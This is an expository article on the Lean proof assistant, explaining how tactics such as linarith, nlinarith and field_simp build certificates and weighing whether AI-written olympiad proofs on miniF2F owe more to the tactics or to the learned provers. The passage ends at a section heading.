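# Tactics or learned models: what produced AI's formal olympiad proofs

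## Tactics, learned provers and the dispute of 2022

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or another program writes the proof in a formal language, spelling out every step, and the proof assistant either confirms that the conclusion follows or reports where the argument fails. Since about 2021, AI researchers have trained language models to write proofs for Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians. They have often tried the models on problems from mathematical olympiads, the contests for secondary-school students that lead up to the yearly International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

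Language models that write proofs in Lean can call on its large stock of tactics, small programs that carry out pieces of a proof. The strongest tactics can finish some olympiad inequalities in a single call. According to Lean's reference manual, Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine a small, trustworthy proof checker with the convenience of automated solvers. If a model writes a formal proof of an olympiad problem but much of the mathematics happens inside a tactic that a programmer wrote years earlier, it is hard to say whether the proof owes more to the model or to the tactic.

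### A short Lean proof, line by line

The following proof shows that 2xy is never larger than x² + y². It adapts an example from *Basics*, a chapter of an introductory Lean textbook.

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x * y + y ^ 2 := by
    have e : x ^ 2 - 2 * x * y + y ^ 2 = (x - y) ^ 2 := by ring
    rw [e]
    exact sq_nonneg (x - y)
  linarith
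```

The first line states the theorem for any real numbers x and y. The word `by` announces that tactics follow.

`have h` introduces an intermediate lemma, a statement that the proof first establishes and then uses (logicians call this a cut). Here the lemma is that x² − 2xy + y² is not negative, and the indented lines prove it. Line three states that the expression equals (x − y)², which the tactic `ring` verifies by ordinary algebra. `rw [e]` rewrites the expression as that square, and `exact sq_nonneg (x - y)` completes the lemma's proof using a fact from Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, that the square of x − y is not negative.

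Before the last line runs, Lean displays this:

```
x y : ℝ
h : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x * y + y ^ 2
⊢ 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2
```

This is the proof state. It lists the open goals, each with the objects and assumptions available for proving it, and the symbol ⊢ marks the statement to prove. Lean's manual defines a tactic as a program that modifies the proof state. A tactic either replaces a goal with zero or more new goals or fails. The proof is complete when no goals remain. In the example, `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, closes the goal because h can be rearranged into it.

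The textbook says that the "only cleverness" in its version is finding h. Without h, `linarith` fails, because it treats xy, x² and y² as unrelated quantities, and for unrelated quantities the inequality is false. The tactics used with h still save work. Elsewhere in the same chapter, expanding (a + b)² by hand takes seven rewriting steps, and `ring` does it in one call.

Most tactic calls take arguments. The proof above can also be written in one line, `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]`, where `nlinarith` is a relative of `linarith` that also handles some nonlinear inequalities. The square brackets contain a hint, a known fact that the tactic can use in its search. The script no longer includes the lemma h, but the hint contains the same idea.

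Another kind of argument is a witness, a concrete object offered as proof that something exists. To prove that some whole number has a square above 50, one can write `use 8`. A tactic for numerical calculation then checks, without help, that 64 is greater than 50.

The correctness of a proof does not depend on the tactics used to write it. Tactics assemble a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a small separate part of the system, the kernel, checks that record. A faulty tactic can therefore produce a confusing error message but not a false theorem. Nobody in the dispute of 2022 questioned whether the proofs were correct.

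The word "tactic" covers a very wide range of programs. *Ablation and the Meno* (2026), which studies what happens to proofs when certain tactics are off limits, sorts tactics into levels. Those at the lowest level only reorganise the proof state, with no automated reasoning, while those at the highest encode knowledge about a particular area of mathematics. For example, `have` does what the writer tells it to do, while `linarith` searches for a combination of inequalities that the writer has not supplied. Each takes up one line, so counting lines tells a reader almost nothing about how much of the reasoning came from the writer and how much from the tactics.

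### How a learned model takes part

In one arrangement, the model proposes individual tactic calls within a search. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the prover behind OpenAI's announcement of that year. In rough outline, the search program picks the most promising open proof state and shows it to a language model, which suggests eight tactic calls. Lean runs each one, and the calls that succeed produce new proof states, which the program adds to its list of open states. The model also estimates how long a proof of each state would be, and the search favours states that look close to finished. The search stops when it reaches a state with no goals left, or after 512 rounds.

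This search runs inside a slower loop, expert iteration, in which the researchers retrain the model on the proofs it has found and then search again. In Bailey's discussion thread *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems* (2022) on the Lean community's chat server, Jason Rute pointed out that a failed attempt by such a system is a search that never reached "no goals", not a wrong proof, so it doesn't quite make sense to ask how many proofs the system got wrong before it got one right.

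In the other arrangement, the model writes an entire proof from the statement, without a search, and Lean accepts or rejects it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) formalises this as a score of 1 for a script that passes and 0 for one that fails. Lean can also report on individual tactics, and a tactic that runs without error counts as a valid step even if the proof later fails. A model working this way has to predict the proof state each tactic will produce, whereas a model inside a search is given the result before it suggests the next tactic.

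Both kinds of prover improve with repeated tries, so researchers report pass@k: the share of problems solved when each may be attempted k times. The k matters a great deal. Take a problem that a prover solves on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for k = 1, about 34% for k = 8 and about 96% for k = 64. (To smooth out luck, Polu and colleagues generally ran 32 attempts per problem and averaged them to get their figures for k = 1 and k = 8.)

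A model that writes whole proofs also produces only one script per attempt, while the search just described can run up to 512 rounds of eight suggestions, or 4,096 tactic calls, and still count as pass@1. This matters when dividing credit between the tactics and the learned model, because a prover that can test thousands of suggestions with little compute does not need each one to be good.

### What "owes more to" can mean

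On 2 February 2022, OpenAI announced Lean proofs of a range of competition problems, two of them adapted from the IMO, in *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*. The company emphasised that its model had invented mathematical terms as arguments for tactics, which it said "cannot be done without a neural language model". A commenter on the internet forum LessWrong thought the tactics had done most of the proving, and said that one of the showcased proofs was just a single call to `nlinarith` with a few hints.

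The claim that "the proof owes more to the tactics" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

It can be a claim about what automation would have achieved alone. To test it, one runs the tactics on the same problems without a learned model and counts the successes. The count depends on which automation one allows. On the example above, `linarith` alone fails, but a slightly more elaborate program, also without a neural network, would succeed at once by trying the square of every difference between two variables as a hint.

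It can also be a claim about loss, measured by removing one part and seeing how much the prover can no longer do. In the example, removing `linarith` makes little difference, since the textbook also finishes the argument by hand in a three-line calculation. Removing h loses the whole proof, unless something else supplies h. These losses need not add up to the number of problems solved. Suppose a prover solves 40 problems out of 100, of which automation alone could solve 5 and the model without its strong tactics could solve 10. Removing the model loses 35 problems and removing the tactics loses 30. The losses total 65, though the prover solved only 40, because many problems needed both parts and are counted twice.

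It can also be a claim about where the mathematical idea came from. This is what most people care about when they ask whether a proof is impressive, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. In the example, the idea is to look at (x − y)², and it came from whoever typed the hint. But some proofs contain no such idea. In *comparing formal proofs of aime_1984_p1*, the blogger betaveros analysed one of OpenAI's proofs, about a sum of 98 terms that a person would handle by pairing neighbouring terms. The tactics in the formal proof instead write out every term and do the arithmetic, so neither the model nor the tactics supplied the pairing idea.

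So the answers can differ for the same proof. Suppose a language model wrote the one-line version of the example. `linarith` alone could not have found it, which is a reason to credit the model. But the tactic deserves credit too, because without one to do the algebra, the hint would have been a true statement and not yet a proof. The model also supplied the idea in the hint, though it is about the first idea anyone would try on an inequality with squares in it. Someone could accept all these facts and still not know whether to call the proof the model's.

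### The positions

People who credit the tactics are usually talking about what automation could have done alone. Their best argument is that the model had few choices to make. For a symmetric inequality in a, b and c, the obvious hints are the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a. There are only eight ways to include or omit these three hints, and a short loop could try them all. If that loop did as well as the neural network, the network would be using more computation than the task needs. Polu and colleagues grant part of this, writing that many olympiad problems meant to be computationally hard for people become trivial for their models through Lean's tactics.

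Polu and colleagues do not accept the conclusion. Their case for the model rests on what they call exogenous arguments, which are terms that do not appear in the proof state and that the prover must therefore make up. These can include hints, witnesses and intermediate lemmas. A tactic such as `nlinarith` is good at combining facts it already has, but it will not come up with an arbitrary useful lemma. They argue that a prover faces an infinite set of possible actions at each step, because a witness or a lemma can be any mathematical expression, so the choice is not always among eight options.

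Although there are infinitely many expressions, a program can list them in order of length and will eventually reach any particular hint, so OpenAI's "cannot be done" is too strong if taken literally. *Nazrin* (2026) removes the infinite choice in another way. It breaks Lean's tactics down into "atomic" ones, so that a prover picks from finitely many options at each step and can still, in principle, prove any valid theorem. A long witness then becomes a long series of small choices, which moves the difficulty into the length of the search. Defenders of the model therefore need to claim that a trained network finds useful terms in thousands of tries where blind enumeration would need astronomically many. That claim is reasonable and testable. It will probably be true of some problems and false of others, and the squares of differences are among the cases where it is most likely to fail.

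Others think nobody can divide the credit. One reason is the sum that came to 65 out of 40. Another is that expert iteration trains a model on the proofs that worked, and they worked because certain tactics could finish them, so the model learns to write proofs that suit those tactics. Polu and colleagues noticed this in their prover's scripts, which used one-line calls where a person would have broken the problem into steps. A fair test with weaker tactics would therefore require training a new model, which would have different habits.

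The fit between model and tactics can still be poor. The mathematician Heather Macbeth rewrote by hand a series of published AI-written proofs of competition problems (Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*). Much of one solution was irrelevant to the result, and a common fault was that the model had not used the full strength of `linarith` and of `simp`, Lean's general simplifier. The provers left much of the tactics' power unused, which counts against the view that they merely relied on their tactics. But some of the steps that look like the model's own contribution did nothing, or did what a tactic would have done anyway, which also weakens the case for crediting the model.

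Credit is not hard to divide on every problem. When automation closes a goal without a hint, the model contributes at most the decision to call it. When a model finds a proof using only tactics that carry out the exact steps it specifies, no credit belongs to a powerful solver. The arguments that credit is inseparable apply to the problems between these two cases, and finding out how many there are requires experiments.

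## How linarith, nlinarith and field_simp work

The tactics at the centre of the dispute follow fixed procedures that a person can carry out by hand on a small problem. Doing so is the easiest way to see which parts of a proof a tactic can find and which parts somebody has to give it.

### linarith: adding inequalities until they contradict

`linarith` handles linear arithmetic, where variables are multiplied only by fixed numbers, so 2x + 3y qualifies and xy does not. Suppose x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 4, and the goal is to prove x + y < 3. (The example comes from the manual of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, whose tactic `lra` does nearly the same job.) A person would probably add the two assumptions to get 3x + 3y ≤ 8, then divide by 3 to get x + y ≤ 8/3. Mathlib's `linarith` proves the goal by contradiction.

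It begins by negating the goal, so x + y ≥ 3 joins the assumptions. It then moves every comparison into the form t R 0, where t is a sum of variables with coefficients and R is <, ≤ or =:

```
A:   x + 2y − 4 ≤ 0
B:   2x + y − 4 ≤ 0
C:   3 − x − y ≤ 0      (the negated goal)
D:   −1 < 0
```

Line D is a trivial truth that the tactic adds in order to cancel leftover constants.

Next comes the search. `linarith` needs a whole number, zero or larger, for each line, such that the left-hand sides multiplied by these numbers add up to exactly 0. At least one line with a strict < must get a positive number. Here 1, 1, 3 and 1 will do:

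1·(x + 2y − 4) + 1·(2x + y − 4) + 3·(3 − x − y) + 1·(−1) = 0

This list of coefficients is the certificate. `ring` confirms that the sum is 0. But every term is at most 0 and one is below 0, so the sum is also less than 0. This gives 0 < 0, a contradiction, so the negated goal must be false.

Mathlib's documentation calls the program that looks for the coefficients an "untrusted oracle". If a bug makes it return a wrong list, the check with `ring` fails and the goal stays open. The proof depends only on the list, so the oracle can use any method to produce it, and users can substitute their own oracle. Lewis separated the search from the rest of the tactic with this in mind in *refactor(tactic/linarith)*, when only one oracle existed.

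Before searching for a proof, `linarith` rewrites its assumptions using the steps in Mathlib's *Linarith preprocessing*. These steps split "P and Q" into two assumptions, turn "not a < b" into a ≥ b, and multiply to remove division by fixed numbers. They also convert statements about natural numbers into statements about integers, add the fact that the quantities involved are nonnegative, and replace a < b between integers with a + 1 ≤ b. If the goal is an equation, `linarith` proves ≤ and ≥ in separate runs.

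### Finding the coefficients

The older of Mathlib's two oracles uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time. To eliminate y, it takes every pair of comparisons in which y has a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in the other, then scales and adds them so that y cancels. In the example, A + 2C gives 2 − x ≤ 0 and B + C gives x − 1 ≤ 0, so x would have to be at least 2 and at most 1. Adding these two comparisons eliminates x and leaves 1 ≤ 0, and adding D gives 0 < 0.

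The new set of comparisons has a solution exactly when the old set had one, according to Mathlib's *The Fourier-Motzkin elimination procedure*. The oracle also records which original comparisons went into each one it derives, and how many times. The final 0 < 0 uses A once, B once, C three times and D once, and those counts are the certificate.

The number of comparisons can grow quickly. Ten comparisons with a positive coefficient on y and ten with a negative one produce a hundred new comparisons, and the next variable has to be eliminated from this larger set. The oracle discards some comparisons it recognises as redundant, but according to Mathlib's documentation it still cannot handle large problems.

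The default is now the simplex algorithm, which treats the coefficients themselves as the unknowns. In the weighted sum, the terms in x, the terms in y and the constants must each cancel. That gives three equations for the four coefficients:

```
  kA + 2kB −  kC      = 0      (terms in x)
 2kA +  kB −  kC      = 0      (terms in y)
−4kA − 4kB + 3kC − kD = 0      (constants)
```

No coefficient may be negative, and kD must be positive because D is the only strict comparison. Finding such coefficients is a linear programming problem, which industry routinely solves with thousands of unknowns. The simplex algorithm moves from one candidate solution to a neighbouring one by exchanging one variable at a time, and choosing the exchanges by Bland's rule guarantees that it stops. The program then reads the certificate off the solution, as Mathlib's *The oracle based on Simplex Algorithm* describes.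 By default, it stores the coefficients in a format suited to tables of mostly zeros, but another format is available for fuller tables.

Over the rational and real numbers, `linarith` is a decision procedure, meaning that it finds a contradiction whenever the comparisons have no common solution. This guarantee relies on Farkas's lemma. In the version that allows strict inequalities, every finite set of linear comparisons with no solution has a certificate. As stated in Mathlib, the guarantee covers any dense order, one in which another number lies between any two.

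The guarantee does not extend to the integers, because they are not dense. Rocq's manual gives the standard example, 2x = 1. No integer satisfies it, but x = 1/2 does, so adding up multiples of the equation can never produce a contradiction. Tactics for integers need an extra rule that rounds bounds to whole numbers. With it, x ≥ 1/2 becomes x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 1/2 becomes x ≤ 0, which contradict each other.

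`linarith` also ignores assumptions of the form t ≠ 0 unless the user asks for them. Each one would split the problem into t < 0 and t > 0, so ten of them would require 1,024 runs.

Because `linarith` is complete, it can close any goal over the real numbers that follows linearly from facts already in the proof state, no matter who calls it. Credit for the proof therefore depends on who put those facts there.

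### nlinarith: one round of multiplication

When Shange Tang asked on the Lean chat server how `nlinarith` manages to prove competition inequalities (Tang (2024), in *How does nlinarith work?*), Leni Aniva looked up the source code and found that it differs from `linarith` by one additional preprocessing step. That step, which follows Coq's tactic `nra`, does two things:

- For every a² or a·a that occurs in the assumptions or the goal, it adds the fact that this square is not negative.
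- For every pair of comparisons, it adds their product with the appropriate sign. From s ≤ 0 and t ≤ 0, for example, it derives st ≥ 0.

After that the ordinary `linarith` search runs, and it treats x², xy, x²y and so on as separate unknowns.

The pairs include each comparison with itself, so n comparisons give n(n − 1)/2 products of different comparisons and n squares, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. Five comparisons yield 15 products, ten yield 55 and twenty yield 210. A hint also counts as a comparison, so adding one to n existing comparisons adds at least n + 1 products, which is a practical reason not to pass `nlinarith` every inequality one can think of.

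`nlinarith` multiplies assumptions in pairs and does not multiply the resulting products again, so it cannot prove some very easy statements on its own. Suppose x, y and z are positive and the goal is xyz > 0. The obvious proof multiplies all three assumptions together. If the caller supplies xy > 0 as a hint, `nlinarith` can multiply that by z > 0 and finish.

It is hard to guess in advance what one round of products will achieve. Dvořák (2023), in *Why does `nlinarith` succeed?*, noticed that the tactic proves 20x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0 without hints and fails on 19x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0. Both are true with room to spare. Mario Carneiro answered by printing the certificate for 2x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0, which is the first inequality divided by ten. If p stands for 2x² − 6x + 9, so that the negated goal is p < 0, the certificate says

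−81 + 18p − 4x⁴ + 4x²p − p² = 0.

If p were negative, every term on the left would be zero or negative, and some would be strictly negative, so the sum could not be 0. A person would have completed the square and written p as 2(x − 3/2)² + 9/2. `nlinarith` could not use that argument because (x − 3/2)² does not occur in the problem. Instead, it produced a less direct proof of degree four, using the products x²·p and p·p.

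The same algebra explains why 19 fails. Take p = kx² − 6x + 9 for any number k. Choosing the coefficients so that the constants and the terms in x, x³ and x⁴ cancel leaves

−81 + 18p − k²x⁴ + 2kx²p − p² = (18k − 36)x².

To eliminate the right-hand side, the tactic has to add a nonnegative multiple of −x² ≤ 0, so it succeeds only if 18k − 36 ≥ 0, which means k ≥ 2. The inequality itself is true for k ≥ 1. The case with 20 has k = 2, exactly on the boundary, and the case with 19 has k = 1.9, just below it. Solving one of these problems and not the other is therefore no evidence of how well a prover understands inequalities.

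### Worked example: a² + b² = 2 implies ab ≤ 1

Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *miniF2F*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, print a proof by a language model that consists of one call with three hints. In current Lean syntax it reads:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h₀ : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The negated goal is ab > 1, or 1 − ab < 0. These are the comparisons available before any multiplication, with the coefficients of a certificate that works:

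| Comparison | Where it comes from | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ab < 0 | negated goal | 2 |
| −(a − b)² ≤ 0 | third hint | 1 |
| a² + b² − 2 = 0 | assumption h₀ | 1 |
| −a² ≤ 0 | first hint | 0 |
| −b² ≤ 0 | second hint | 0 |

Written out, the certificate is

2·(1 − ab) + 1·(−(a − b)²) + 1·(a² + b² − 2) = 0.

Expanding the left-hand side gives 2 − 2ab − a² + 2ab − b² + a² + b² − 2, and everything cancels.

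Two of the three hints, a² ≥ 0 and b² ≥ 0, are unnecessary. They have coefficient 0 in the certificate, and `nlinarith` would have added them anyway because both squares occur in h₀. The certificate also contains no product of two comparisons, so the rest of the proof is linear once someone supplies (a − b)² ≥ 0.

Zheng and colleagues report that `nlinarith` fails without hints. The search treats a², b² and ab as unrelated unknowns, so it cannot rule out a² = 1, b² = 1 and ab = 1.2. No real a and b give these values, but the values satisfy the assumption, the negated goal and both squares. Multiplying comparisons does not help, because a²b² = 1.5, a⁴ = b⁴ = 0.5 and a³b = ab³ = 1.2 satisfy all the products as well. Since these values are consistent with every available fact, no certificate can exist. The third hint rules them out, because (a − b)² would be 1 − 2.4 + 1 = −0.4.

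So the model supplied one useful fact, once again the square of a difference, and the proof does not exist without it.

Hints do not always match the proof so neatly. Zhu (2025), in *How does nlinarith prove this conclusion?*, had come across a proof of x⁴ + 4x + 3 ≥ 0 from the hints (x²)² ≥ 0 and (x + 1)² ≥ 0, and could not combine the two into the polynomial. Kevin Buzzard replied that the polynomial equals (x² − 1)² + 2(x + 1)². That is a complete proof, but (x² − 1)² is not one of the hints. `nlinarith` can do without it by multiplying. With p for the polynomial, one certificate amounts to the identity

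p + (x + 1)²·p = 5(x + 1)² + (x + 1)⁴ + x⁴(x + 1)².

If p were negative, the left-hand side would be negative, but the right-hand side cannot be. Every term is a hint, the negated goal, or a product of two of these. Whoever wrote the hints didn't need to have this identity or Buzzard's in mind, because the tactic could find the rest of the proof from a plausible guess at two squares. The two scripts look alike, even though the hint contains practically the whole idea in the example with a² + b² = 2 and perhaps half of it here.

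### Programs that look for the squares themselves

Some automation, unlike `nlinarith`, finds the squares without help. A sum-of-squares certificate for a polynomial f, in the definition that Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, use, is a list of polynomials f₁, …, fₘ with

f = f₁² + f₂² + … + fₘ².

Such an identity proves that f is never negative. To search for one, a program forms a vector v of all products of variables with degree up to half that of f, then looks for a symmetric matrix G with f = vᵀGv. G must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀGv is never negative, whatever numbers v contains. For a polynomial of degree 4, G has 10 rows if there are 3 variables and 66 if there are 10. Standard numerical methods can find G if it exists, but they return rounded decimals, and a proof needs exact numbers.

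A tactic of this kind, leanprover's *sos* (2026), appeared for Lean in May 2026. It calls a numerical solver, rounds the result to fractions, splits it into squares and has Lean's kernel check the identity. It proves a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca ≥ 0 without a hint, whereas a user of `nlinarith` would normally supply squares of differences. The design follows a procedure that John Harrison published in 2007. Rocq has a related tactic, `psatz`, which can also search for proofs of higher and higher degree, while `nra` stops after one round of products. So when `nlinarith` fails, I would be wary of concluding that no automation could have found the missing square.

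Zuo and colleagues give the same job to a language model, which they trained on more than a million artificial polynomials with known decompositions into squares. The model proposes an approximate decomposition, a conventional program corrects the numbers until the identity is exact, and a template turns the result into a Lean proof. On their 522 test problems, some with 10 variables, this combination did better than the purely symbolic methods and the other language-model systems they tried. A learned guess can therefore help even where a complete search method exists, because that method becomes slow as the number of variables grows.

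### field_simp: getting rid of fractions

To `linarith`, a fraction such as a/b is one more opaque unknown. `field_simp` rewrites an expression as a single fraction n/d, with no division sign left in n or d, and in an equation it then clears the denominator by cross-multiplying. An example in Mathlib's *field_simp tactic* starts from

(x + 1/x)² + (x + 1/x) = 1

and ends with (x² + 1)(x² + 1 + x) = x².

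`field_simp` represents a product as a list of basic expressions with exponents, so x/y² becomes x to the power 1 and y to the power −2. It adds exponents to multiply and subtracts them to divide. Expressions with positive exponents then go in the numerator, and those with negative exponents go in the denominator.

Before `field_simp` replaces x/x with 1, it needs a proof that x ≠ 0, because Lean defines division by zero to give 0, which makes 0/0 equal 0. A helper program called the discharger tries to prove that x ≠ 0 from the assumptions and known facts about the number system. The caller can help by passing facts in square brackets. If the discharger fails, `field_simp` skips the step. For an inequality, the cancelled factor must be positive, since multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

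After `field_simp`, `ring` can often prove the identity that remains, and the two are used together so often that Mathlib now has a tactic, `field`, that runs both. Mathlib's *A tactic for proving algebraic goals in a field* limits the scope of `field` to equations that hold in any field as long as the denominators are not zero, such as x/(x + y) + y/(x + y) = 1. This excludes equations that are true only under some further assumption.

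Until 2025, `field_simp` essentially called the general simplifier `simp` with a special set of rewriting rules, so it also performed simplifications that had nothing to do with fractions. In August 2025 a new implementation separated the work on fractions from this general simplification (Rothgang (2025), in *PR for new field_simp implementation*). Heather Macbeth explained in the discussion that many existing proofs broke because they had relied on the extra simplification. Replacing the call with `simp [field]`, which runs a version of the new procedure inside `simp`, repaired about 80% of them, and the rest had to be fixed individually. On one slow example, the new version cut the computing effort from 19,983 to 2,979 of Lean's units. It does not handle variable exponents, so given (c/M)ⁿ·Mⁿ = cⁿ, it does nothing until the user rewrites (c/M)ⁿ as cⁿ/Mⁿ.

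This complicates comparisons between provers from different years. A model trained on older scripts will write `field_simp` calls that rely on the old side effects, and some of those calls will fail under a newer Mathlib even though the mathematics is sound.

### Worked example: AMC 12, 2000, problem 11

The AMC 12 is an American multiple-choice contest. In this problem, two non-zero real numbers satisfy ab = a − b, and contestants must choose which of five values a/b + b/a − ab can take. The formal statement in miniF2F already includes the right answer, so a prover only has to show that the expression equals 2.

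Zheng and colleagues print a Lean proof in three steps. The first is `field_simp`, with the two facts a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 as arguments. Multiplying by ab turns the goal into

a² + b² − (ab)² = 2ab,

apart from the order of the terms. `ring` cannot finish here, because the equation is not an identity. For a = b = 1 it would say that 1 = 2. It depends on the assumption ab = a − b, and somebody has to decide where to use that.

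The substitution belongs inside the square. Replacing (ab)² by (a − b)² gives a² + b² − (a² − 2ab + b²) = 2ab, which is true for all a and b, and `ring` verifies it. Replacing the ab on the right as well leaves 2ab = 2(a − b), which requires using the assumption again. The printed proof substitutes with `simp only`, which keeps rewriting until nothing changes and so also replaces the new copies of ab that appear when it expands the square. Then `ring` closes the goal.

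One can also write this step as a certificate. The difference between the two sides of the cleared equation is (a − b)² − (ab)², which factors as (a − b − ab)(a − b + ab), and the assumption makes the first factor zero. The coefficient of the assumption is therefore the polynomial a − b + ab, whereas the coefficients in the certificates for inequalities were numbers.

After `field_simp`, one small decision is left. The problem contains a single equation to substitute, so a program that tried rewriting with each assumption in turn would find it on the first attempt. The contestant's difficulty was mostly in keeping track of the fractions, which the tactic handles.

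### The other tactics that appear in these proofs

Several more tactics turn up constantly in AI-written proofs:

- `norm_num` evaluates expressions with concrete numbers. It can prove that 97 is prime, for example.
- `ring` proves equations that follow from the laws of addition and multiplication alone, by bringing both sides to a standard form and comparing them.
- `simp` rewrites the goal again and again with library facts that users have marked as simplifications, such as x + 0 = x.
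- `omega` solves linear problems over the integers and natural numbers, including ones that involve remainders on division by a fixed number. It covers much of what `linarith` misses there.
- `aesop` runs a tree search over proof steps that users have registered as rules, trying the more promising ones first.
- `grind` is a newer general-purpose tactic that borrows methods from industrial logic solvers. It keeps track of which expressions are equal, splits into cases, applies library facts that match the goal and calls on built-in arithmetic solvers.

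In 2021, Zheng and colleagues found that a fixed search over tactics like these, with no learned model, solved 18% of miniF2F's test problems.

### What is left for the caller

Each of these programs searches a space that its programmer defined in advance. `linarith` searches for coefficients, `sos` for squares, and `simp` for rewriting steps from a list. Proofs often need something that nobody has written a program to search for.

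The clearest example is a witness. To show that some prime number is larger than n, Euclid's argument takes a prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Checking that this factor is larger than n is fairly mechanical, but no arithmetic tactic will produce the expression n! + 1. Benchmarks sometimes remove this step. Zheng and colleagues formalised "find all" problems with the answer included in the statement, and they acknowledge that proving a given answer can be much easier than solving the original problem.

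Induction, which proves a statement for n = 1 and then shows that each case implies the next, raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the goal is to prove that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is always less than 2. A direct induction gets stuck because the sum up to n could be below 2 and the next term could still push it over. The standard remedy is to prove the stronger statement that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n. Somebody has to think of that bound, but the step from n to n + 1 then reduces to n(n + 1) ≤ (n + 1)², and `field_simp` and `nlinarith` are well suited to calculations like that.

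Some proofs need an unexpected lemma. Bailey (2025), in *Can `nlinarith` prove the Motzkin polynomial positive?*, asked about the polynomial 1 − 3x²y² + x²y⁴ + x⁴y², which is never negative but is not a sum of squares of polynomials. (It equals 0 at x = y = 1, so it is not strictly positive.) The `sos` tactic fails on it. Jeremy Tan proved that it is never negative using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, by which the average of three non-negative numbers is at least the cube root of their product. Tan applied it to 1, x²y⁴ and x⁴y², whose product has the cube root x²y². After some rewriting, the proof ends with `linarith` with no arguments.

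A language model could not necessarily supply what the tactics lacked. The one that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2021 failed on problems that needed an intermediate lemma, a witness that was hard to generate, or more than about two non-trivial steps.

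## The same language model with and without tactics: miniF2F in 2021

In 2021, Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of language model for two proof assistants, one rich in tactics and one without any, and gave both models the same problems from their benchmark, miniF2F. Comparing the results is one way to find out what tactics contribute. The team also ran a search that used tactics but no model.

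### What is in miniF2F

The benchmark has 488 problems, split into two halves of 244 for validation and testing. The halves have the same make-up:

| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| IMO | 20 |
| AIME, an American invitational contest | 15 |
| AMC, the contests that lead up to the AIME | 45 |
| MATH, a collection of exercises graded from 1 to 5: algebra | 70 |
| MATH: number theory | 60 |
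| Other exercises in algebra, number theory and induction | 34 |

More than half of the problems in miniF2F come from the MATH dataset, whose easiest exercises are ordinary school algebra. Fewer than one in ten come from the IMO, although people usually call miniF2F an olympiad benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues wanted statements that most proof assistants could express. In 2021 that largely excluded geometry and combinatorics, which usually make up about half of an IMO paper. This left mostly algebra, number theory and inequalities, the areas that `linarith`, `nlinarith`, `ring` and `norm_num` were written for. These tactics would have been much less useful on a benchmark heavy in geometry.

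Including the answer in the formal statement makes some problems much easier and others only slightly easier. In IMO 1997, problem 5, contestants had to find all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x. The formal version lists the three solutions and requires a proof that there are no others, which is still hard. An AMC problem from 2000 becomes much easier. Contestants had to find the largest value of AMC + AM + MC + AC when A, M and C are non-negative integers that add up to 12. The formal version only requires a proof that the expression is at most 112, so a prover need not find 112 or show that any choice of A, M and C reaches it.

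Word problems caused a different difficulty. When translating one into formal language was most of the work, Zheng and colleagues left it out.

### The three provers

The prover without a model is the tidy baseline, named after a Lean tactic that tries a fixed list of other tactics. In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) had turned it into a search that works like a model-guided one, except that the suggestions for every proof state come from the fixed list. Their list has 13 basic tactics, such as `assumption`, which closes a goal that is already among the assumptions. Zheng and colleagues put four stronger tactics ahead of these: `nlinarith`, `linarith`, `norm_num` and `ring_nf`, a relative of `ring` that rewrites expressions in a standard form. The search uses the same list for every problem and gives the tactics no hints.

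This search solved 44 of the 244 test problems. It found all 44 within eight rounds, or at most 136 tactic calls per problem, and raising the limit to 128 rounds solved no more. One pass through the list was enough for 23 of them, so a single tactic call with no arguments solves almost a tenth of the test problems. Lean's `tidy` tactic, which lacks the four additions, solved 13.

The other two provers use GPT-f, a language model that OpenAI built for theorem proving. Both versions have 700 million parameters and were pretrained on the same mixture of code and mathematical text from the web. The Lean version then learned from Mathlib by the method of Han and colleagues. The other version writes proofs for Metamath, a proof assistant in which every step applies an earlier theorem and states what to substitute for its variables.

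*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) illustrates Metamath with a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. The first step uses the fact that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, so the prover has to name the third. If it picks 4 + 1, it must then prove 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, the second of which is the definition of 5. Even for this simple equation, a model working in Metamath has to invent a term that doesn't appear in the goal, whereas Lean's `norm_num` tactic proves the equation in one call.

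These are the results on the test half:

| Prover | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 8 attempts | Average proof length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy baseline, Lean | 18.0% | n/a | 1.8 steps |
| GPT-f, Lean | 24.6% | 29.2% | 2.5 steps |
| GPT-f, Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% | 20.3 steps |

The tidy baseline has no random element, so running it again would give the same result. Each search could expand up to 128 proof states. GPT-f proposed 16 steps for each state and the baseline 17, so all three provers could try a little over 2,000 steps per attempt. The scores on the validation half are similar.

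The average proof lengths include only proofs that a prover found. In Metamath, the prover solved only three or four problems, presumably among the easiest, so its average of 20 steps is a poor guide to how long proofs of the other 240 would have been.

### How many successes needed a model

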